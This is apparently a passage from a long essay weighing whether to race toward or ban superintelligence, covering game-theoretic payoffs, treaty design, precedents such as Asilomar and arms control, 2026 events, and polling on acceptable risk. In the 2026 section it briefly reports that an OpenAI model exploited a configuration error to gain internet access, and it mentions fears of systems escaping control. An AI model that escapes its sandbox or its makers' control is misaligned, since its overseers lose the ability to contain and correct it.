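At a 10% risk, each country does better by racing whatever the other does, but if both race, each gets a payoff of 72 instead of the 78 it would get if both held back. An agreement to hold back would therefore need penalties to survive. At a 30% risk, a country would rather hold back if it expects its rival to do the same, because being ahead is not worth the extra danger. It races only if it expects its rival to race, so reliable inspections might be enough to sustain an agreement. Countries start to prefer holding back when their rival does at a risk of about 22%.

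Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* argues that nuclear weapons are tools under human control, whereas a superintelligence could pursue its own objectives. If so, a government has less to gain by cheating on a ban than on an arms treaty. But leaders will be less tempted to cheat only if they believe a superintelligence could act against their wishes. On 13 September, when a reporter asked Trump about slowing down, he answered, "Whoever wins AI wins", according to Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026).

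A leading country can also slow down a little without its rival's agreement. Amodei thinks American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If every American company copied Anthropic's six-week delay, it would use up an eighth to a quarter of that lead. Six waits of 60 to 90 days could use up all of it, unless China slowed down too or American limits on chip exports held China back. Amodei supports those limits, but they make it harder to persuade China to cooperate. Trump puts the American lead at "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", which would allow a longer slowdown, though he draws the opposite conclusion.

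Racing may be no more stable than restraint. In a March 2025 paper, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that a state that openly sought a monopoly on superintelligence would provoke its rivals to sabotage it, perhaps by attacking its data centres. An accelerationist who rejects a treaty because it might lead to military strikes should also consider whether a race would lead to them.

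### How a pause could end badly, or never end

If companies kept making chips during a pause, the first training run afterward could be enormous. If the world's stock of AI chips doubled every year, there would be eight times as many after a three-year pause. A developer might then jump from today's models to something far more powerful, without the intermediate systems that could have revealed problems. This is one reason Bostrom fears that a badly designed pause could backfire.

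MIRI would address this by monitoring chip production and large clusters as well as training. A body with the power to stop development could also make it resume in small steps. This argument is convincing as long as the body exists. If the treaty collapsed because one side suspected the other of cheating, both could restart at full speed with all the chips they had saved. A six-week pause would hardly have this problem, since on the same assumption the stock of chips would grow by only about 8%.

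The opposite fear is that a temporary rule becomes permanent, and accelerationists often point to nuclear power. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American regulators made reactors slower and more expensive to build. Utilities ordered no new ones for about three decades after 1978, and coal plants kept polluting the air. But regulation was only one cause, since construction costs had begun to rise and orders to fall before the accident, partly because demand for electricity was growing more slowly. The industry also survived, and its reactors still produce nearly a fifth of American electricity.

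A closer comparison is California's 1976 ban on new nuclear plants, which applies until the federal government approves a way to dispose of the most dangerous waste permanently. Politicians could not agree on where to put the waste, and the ban was still in force in 2025. A ban on superintelligence until scientists agreed it was safe could continue for a similar reason, because someone would always disagree. An expiry date would avoid this, but it would also let a dangerous project go ahead when time ran out. A compromise would be a ban that lapses unless governments vote to renew it.

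### Who would control the controllers

A body strong enough to enforce a ban could abuse its power. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but never about aligning the officials who could shut it down. He also expects large companies to shape the rules and shut out smaller rivals, according to Freedom Bunker. Amodei would exempt smaller companies, which partly addresses this second concern, but they would lose the exemption once they began to compete with Anthropic at the frontier.

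Under MIRI's plan, the United States and China would govern the body by unanimous agreement, so neither could use it against the other, but other countries would have no vote at first. Yudkowsky and Soares instead propose a council of 15 countries that could settle most questions by majority vote. Under both plans, the director could tighten the limits in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

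The limits would leave home computers and most personal use alone, so the plans would not require officials to watch everyone. Officials would still have to watch large data centres and some researchers, which is a serious intrusion. People should weigh that intrusion against the power that a successful race would create, because a company or government that controlled the only superintelligence could have more power than any inspector and answer to no council.

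### Earlier examples of restraint

Geneticists paused potentially dangerous research in the 1970s without bringing on stagnation. In July 1974 Paul Berg and other leading biologists asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, because they feared creating a new disease. Scientists largely complied. At a conference at Asilomar, California, the following February, they replaced the pause with safety rules that were stricter for riskier experiments. Regulators relaxed the rules over the next few years as the feared dangers did not appear, and in 1982 the United States approved human insulin made by genetically altered bacteria.

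This is good evidence that a short pause can end on time and still lead to a new medicine. It is weaker evidence about AI, because the scientists belonged to a small community, mostly depended on public grants, and could study the danger on a small scale, and because nobody had yet invested hundreds of billions of dollars in the work. A better parallel for a lasting ban may be the widespread refusal to create genetically edited babies. It has mostly held, but in 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had made two, and a court sent him to prison. Genetics could survive that violation, but a ban on superintelligence would have to hold without exception if, as Yudkowsky and Soares think, humanity could not survive even one.

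Arms control has a mixed record. As Yudkowsky and Soares note, the Non-Proliferation Treaty probably kept the number of countries with nuclear weapons low, but India, Pakistan and Israel acquired them without signing it, and North Korea did so after leaving. States agreed in the 1990s not to use lasers designed to blind people, which shows that governments can ban a weapon before it becomes common. But blinding lasers offered armies little that other weapons did not, whereas AI offers them a great deal.

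At a rally in September, Senator Bernie Sanders cited the nuclear arms agreement between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev as proof that rivals can make such a deal, as Common Dreams' *'End the AI Arms Race,' Casar Says at Pro-Human Assembly* (2026) reports. Their 1987 treaty eliminated nearly 2,700 missiles and let each side inspect the other's sites. It lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew and accused Russia of cheating. The 1972 convention against biological weapons had no inspections, and the Soviet Union signed it while secretly running a huge weapons programme.

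These cases support an AI treaty only if countries can check that others are keeping it. Inspectors can count missiles, and large data centres are hard to hide because they use so much electricity, but nobody can count ideas for training AI more cheaply. So the comparison works fairly well for limits on chips but much less well for limits on research.

### What happened in 2026

A coordinated slowdown looked possible for a few days in September. Amodei published his essay on 12 September, and *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest AI laboratories had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. But *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) listed obstacles to a slowdown, including competition at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit and opposition from Trump. On 14 September Trump said the only control AI needed was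 a strong, smart president. Vice President Vance compared the companies' requests for regulation to a Trojan horse.

OpenAI then stopped training its most capable models because one of them had exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October, after OpenAI's agents had exposed more weaknesses and staff had repaired them. OpenAI paused for a clear purpose and resumed when it judged the work done. However, METR and Redwood Research had separately found other flaws and had not verified OpenAI's repairs to them. The episode also provides little evidence about longer pauses, since 11 days barely affected OpenAI's competitive position.

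Google released four new Gemini models between mid-October and 18 November, while Anthropic was preparing to delay its next model. On 30 November, a few hours after Amodei's second essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed flexible limits on how far a superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. If the companies agreed on such a limit, they would still need a way to measure it.

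The American government has preferred voluntary measures. On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord may improve how companies manage risks, but no court can enforce it, and it does not commit them to slow down.

Trump and Xi Jinping have talked about AI several times, and after their September summit in Washington the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on its risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Trump told reporters the same week that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The channel could stop an accident from becoming a war, and MIRI lists secure communication among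 the early steps towards its treaty, but the channel doesn't limit what either country builds.

On 14 November campaigners marched in about twenty cities to demand that Presidents Trump and Xi negotiate a ban on superintelligence. Soares joined the march in Washington. About 150 people marched in San Francisco and about a hundred in Paris, according to La Nación's *Manifestantes piden a Trump y Xi un tratado para frenar la carrera*, so the movement's public support had not yet led to large protests.

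EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen five days later, Trump opposed global rules for AI, while Xi urged the two countries to prevent security risks together. But they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, according to the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That would reduce the danger of a machine starting a war, but doomers mainly fear a system escaping its makers' control, which could happen without any military role. Bessent added that American laboratories needed to keep their lead over China. The US government tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips the same week. The two presidents planned to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

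## Who bears the risk, and how much people would accept

Whatever governments decide about superintelligence will suit some people much better than others. Jones and Bostrom mostly give one answer for a whole population, but their models can also show how the answer changes with a person's age, health and income.

### Age and health

Bostrom's 97% cutoff for launching now rather than never (1 − 40/1,400) is for an average person with 40 years left. The table gives the cutoffs for a sick woman with 5 years left and a healthy young man with 60, first if success would let people live another 1,400 years, and then if it would add only 20 years to each life.

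| | Success gives 1,400 years | Success adds 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years left | 99.6% | 80% |
| 60 years left | 95.7% | 25% |

If success brings 1,400 years of life, a woman with a life expectancy of 5 years and a man with one of 60 should both prefer launching to never launching at almost any risk. If success adds only 20 years, their interests conflict whenever the risk is between 25% and 80%. At 50%, for example, a launch raises her life expectancy to 12.5 years but lowers his to 40.

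They also differ about waiting. A healthy 20-year-old has only about a 0.7% chance of dying in the next ten years, so a ten-year delay is worth it to him if it lowers the extinction risk by even one percentage point. The woman has about an 86% chance of dying in that time, if her risk is the same every year. Even if ten years of research would remove the danger completely and success would bring 1,400 years of life, she should wait only if a launch today were at least about 86% likely to kill everyone.

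*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* concludes that, other things being equal, people who are old, sick or poor should want an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable. People with miserable lives have less to lose, and poor people can generally expect to die sooner, even though poor countries have younger populations. Bostrom says a government that gives extra weight to the worst off should therefore launch sooner than his averages suggest.

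The best date to launch superintelligence depends on who counts as worst off. On what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, dying before about 70 is a misfortune, but living far beyond that adds little. Young people would then have the stronger claim, because a failed launch could deprive them of the ordinary lifespan that old people have already had, and the best launch date would be much later. Bostrom rejects this view. He thinks extra years in old age seem less valuable mainly because they now bring illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people value their lives, but it doesn't show that it is fair to risk 70 years of a child's life to give someone aged 80 a chance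 of more.

### Income

Extra consumption is worth more to people who have little. The table applies Jones's second model, with γ set to 2, to people at three levels of consumption.

| Yearly consumption | Cutoff for faster growth alone | Cutoff if AI also halves mortality |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 10% | 33% |
| $40,000 (American average) | 4.9% | 29% |
| $80,000 | 2.4% | 27% |

If AI only raises growth, the poorest of the three should accept about four times as much risk as the richest. If it also halves mortality, the levels of risk they should accept are much closer, because all three value a longer life highly. As SIEPR notes, these results suggest that poor countries might tolerate more risk from AI than rich ones if it greatly raised their living standards.

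The model is a poor guide to how much more. With γ at 2, its formula gives life no value when consumption is about $5,700 a year, yet billions of people live on less than that and plainly want to keep living. Jones also assumes that everyone's consumption grows at the same rate. If the owners of AI companies kept most of the gains, poor people would face the same danger without the benefit meant to justify it.

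By the same reasoning, wealth should make the founders of AI companies more cautious than the public. If they take bigger risks, they must have other reasons, such as an unusually low γ or a belief that the danger is small. Bostrom also mentions glory, profit and influence.

### The argument from consent

These differences would matter less if people could choose for themselves, but nobody can opt out of extinction. Many people believe it is wrong to put someone's life at serious risk without permission, even if that person would probably benefit. Proponents of the argument from consent say that a few AI companies are doing this to everyone, and therefore need the public's permission to continue. The companies don't appear to have it. In Anthropic's (2026) survey of nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025, only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about AI development, according to Futurum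 Group's *Americans Want AI to Cure Cancer*.

The argument requires only a risk too large to dismiss, not a high p(doom). It also doesn't assume that AI's risks outweigh its expected benefits, since doing something to people without their consent can wrong them even if they benefit, as when a surgeon successfully operates on an unwilling patient.

Accelerationists can reply that every large technology puts people at risk without each person's consent. Drivers endanger pedestrians, aircraft can crash on people who never fly, and nobody could build a power station if everyone had a veto. This is a good reason not to require unanimous consent. But governments license drivers and aircraft, limit the dangers and make those who cause harm pay compensation. American AI companies have mostly made voluntary promises, and nobody could compensate the victims of extinction. The comparison therefore supports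 seeking the public's permission through governments rather than letting companies decide alone.

They can also reply that if superintelligence could save people who are now dying, whoever delays it is making a decision about those people's lives without their consent. Doomers might answer that disease kills these people, whereas a failed launch would kill people whom a company had put in danger, and many people think causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one. But a ban also stops others from offering a cure, as a drug regulator does when it keeps an unproven medicine from a dying patient, and that patient has a legitimate complaint.

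A patient who takes an unproven medicine mostly risks her own life, while launching superintelligence would also risk the lives of healthy people who had refused the gamble. Few people think a patient may endanger her neighbours' lives for a chance of a cure. Both would impose a risk on people who never agreed to it, so a patient's right to gamble with her own life isn't enough to justify launching superintelligence.

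Neither choice can have everyone's consent, so the argument is more useful for settling who should decide than what they should decide. A public that knowingly accepted a 5% risk would meet its standard. The October 2025 statement against superintelligence, which made public support a condition for lifting a ban, didn't specify how many people would have to agree, or in which countries. Americans make up only about 4% of the world's population, so even a referendum in the United States would leave out nearly everyone at risk.

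### Risks that other industries may impose

Regulators limit how much danger an industry may impose on people who haven't agreed to it. To compare AI's risk with those limits, suppose AI has a 5% chance of causing human extinction, spread evenly over 20 years. Each person's risk of dying from it is then about 1 in 400 a year.

| Activity | Limit or actual risk of death |
|---|---|
| Living near an American nuclear plant | 1 in 2 million a year from the immediate effects of an accident |
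| Flying 100 hours a year | about 1 in 100,000 a year from failures of the aircraft's systems |
| Living near a hazardous site in Britain | 1 in 10,000 a year |
| AI, on the assumption above | 1 in 400 a year |
| Heart bypass surgery | 1 in 50 to 1 in 30, once |

The nuclear figure comes from a safety goal that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set in 1986. Under that goal, accidents at a plant should add no more than 0.1% to its neighbours' risk of accidental death. For airliners, American and European rules limit each type of failure that would destroy the aircraft to about once in a billion flight hours. The figure in the table combines that limit with the rules' assumption that there are about a hundred such possible failures. Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats 1 in 10,000 a year as the highest risk that an industry may impose on members of the public for the good of society.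 The figure for surgery is an approximate death rate, not a limit.

On these assumptions, the risk from AI is 25 times the British limit and 5,000 times the American nuclear goal. Even a 0.2% chance of extinction over 20 years, roughly the optimist's figure in the earlier table, would only just meet the British limit. The Health and Safety Executive is also stricter about accidents that kill many people at once. It considers an accident that kills 50 people intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years.

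Accelerationists can fairly say that these limits suit technologies people could do without. A town that refuses a nuclear plant can usually get its electricity elsewhere. Bypass patients accept a much higher risk because their disease is likely to kill them, and Bostrom thinks everyone is in a similar position. But surgeons know their death rates from hundreds of thousands of operations, and their patients agree to the risk. In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr estimated that people accept risks about a thousand times greater from activities they choose than from ones imposed on them. Psychologists later argued that dread and the possibility of mass death explained much of the difference. Extinction from AI would be involuntary and dreaded, and it would kill everyone, so by either explanation people should tolerate less risk from it than from surgery.

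These limits reflect what societies demand, which may not be what is best for them. Very strict rules can also cause deaths by keeping coal plants open or delaying cures.

### What people say they want

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a late September poll on the pace of development. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) gives the results as 64% "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* similarly found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

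A more detailed survey, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), questioned 2,000 American adults in the week to 5 October 2025. They first read a description of "superhuman AI", meaning systems that significantly exceed the best human performance at virtually all mental tasks. Asked how developers should proceed, 30% said they should never build it, and another 34% said they should build it only after confirming that people can control it and make it safe. Campaigners often cite the combined 64% as support for a ban. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), by the Future of Life Institute, the campaign group that published the survey, adds that only 5% wanted superhuman AI as quickly as possible. When asked about several policies for advanced AI, 64% supported an "immediate pause" until someone proves the technology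 safe, and 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development.

Opposition was still widespread a year later. Mousicos (2026) reports in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* that over half of US voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI.

People's opinions don't clearly follow the interests the models imply. In Bryson Gillette's survey, opponents of superhuman AI tended to be older and supporters younger, the reverse of what Bostrom's reasoning suggests. An AP-NORC poll about AI in general found the opposite age pattern, with 70% of people under 30 saying it was developing too fast, compared with 60% of those aged 60 or over (Pointer, 2026, *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast*). Income doesn't fit Jones's model well either. An immediate pause was the second most popular policy among households earning under $50,000, but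 it wasn't in the top three for those earning over $100,000.

Bostrom accepts that people's stated preferences may differ from their self-interest, partly because they disagree about the danger. Häggström, who is 58 and hopes to reach 65, finds the case for developing AI quickly abhorrent because he thinks AI might kill him before then. Poorer people may also doubt that they would receive much of the new wealth.

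### How wording changes the answers

*AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* describes two American surveys that show how much the answers offered affect the results. When people could say that the pace of AI was fine or that they weren't sure, about 49% said it was too fast. When another pollster asked whether they would prefer to slow AI down or speed it up, 72% chose slowing down and 8% speeding up. In a more detailed version of that question, 72% still chose slowing down, but 15% chose speeding up.

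Reports of polls can also change what the results mean. Pointer writes that 70% of people under 30 think "the technology should be slowed", but AP-NORC asked only whether it was developing too fast. Someone could think AI is developing too fast and still oppose a slowdown because they expect China to keep developing it.

A poll question can also include an argument for one side. In 2023 YouGov asked about a six-month pause after telling people that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for one, citing "profound risks to society and humanity". The question gave no reason to oppose the pause.

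Bryson Gillette's respondents read that AI had both supporters and critics, but the answer about confirming safety first is still hard to reject because it leaves out how long that might take, what would count as confirmation and who might die in the meantime. Some respondents also seem to have agreed with whatever policy they read. Among people who work in AI, 52% supported unrestricted development, but heavily regulated development had the most support, so some must have supported both.

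Campaigners can exaggerate such results. In the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the institute's president, Max Tegmark, claims that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He counts everyone except the 5% who wanted superintelligence as quickly as possible, including about 11% who were content for companies to develop it through normal business processes.

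Support for caution may also be shallow. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that extinction was the least effective theme in every group, while jobs and children were the most effective. So the large majorities for slowing down may partly reflect worries about work and family, and might not last if slowing down became expensive.

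### Whether anyone has asked about the trade-off

Some surveys put benefits and risks in the same question. The Lowy Institute's *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026) asked Australians to weigh AI's potential benefits and risks to society. Between 2024 and 2026, the share who thought the risks were greater rose from 52% to 64%, and the share who thought the benefits were greater fell from 45% to 34%. Research!America's *As AI becomes mainstream, public opinion shifts* had Americans choose between a statement about AI's "tremendous potential to improve life" and one about significant risks. In 2026, 43% chose the first and 49% the second. But the risks named in the second statement were things like job loss and loss of privacy, and neither survey mentioned extinction or gave any probabilities.

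Bryson Gillette's survey did mention extinction, but it had people rate each benefit and risk separately. Of those surveyed, 67% said that solving all major scientific challenges was a good reason to develop superhuman AI, and 66% said that the potential extinction of humanity was a good reason not to. At least 33% must therefore have agreed with both, and their answers don't show how much risk they would accept for the benefits.

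Unlike these polls, the informal online vote *Should we build ASI* asks people to weigh a stated chance of extinction against stated benefits. It offers a 90% chance of a world without disease, where people live as long as they want and everyone is richer than the richest person today, and a 10% chance that every human dies. But the people who choose to take part don't represent the public. The question also assumes that experts know the odds, and it leaves out the option of waiting for the odds to improve. A pollster could learn more by giving random samples of people different odds and benefits, and letting them choose between launching now, launching in ten years at a lower risk, and never launching.
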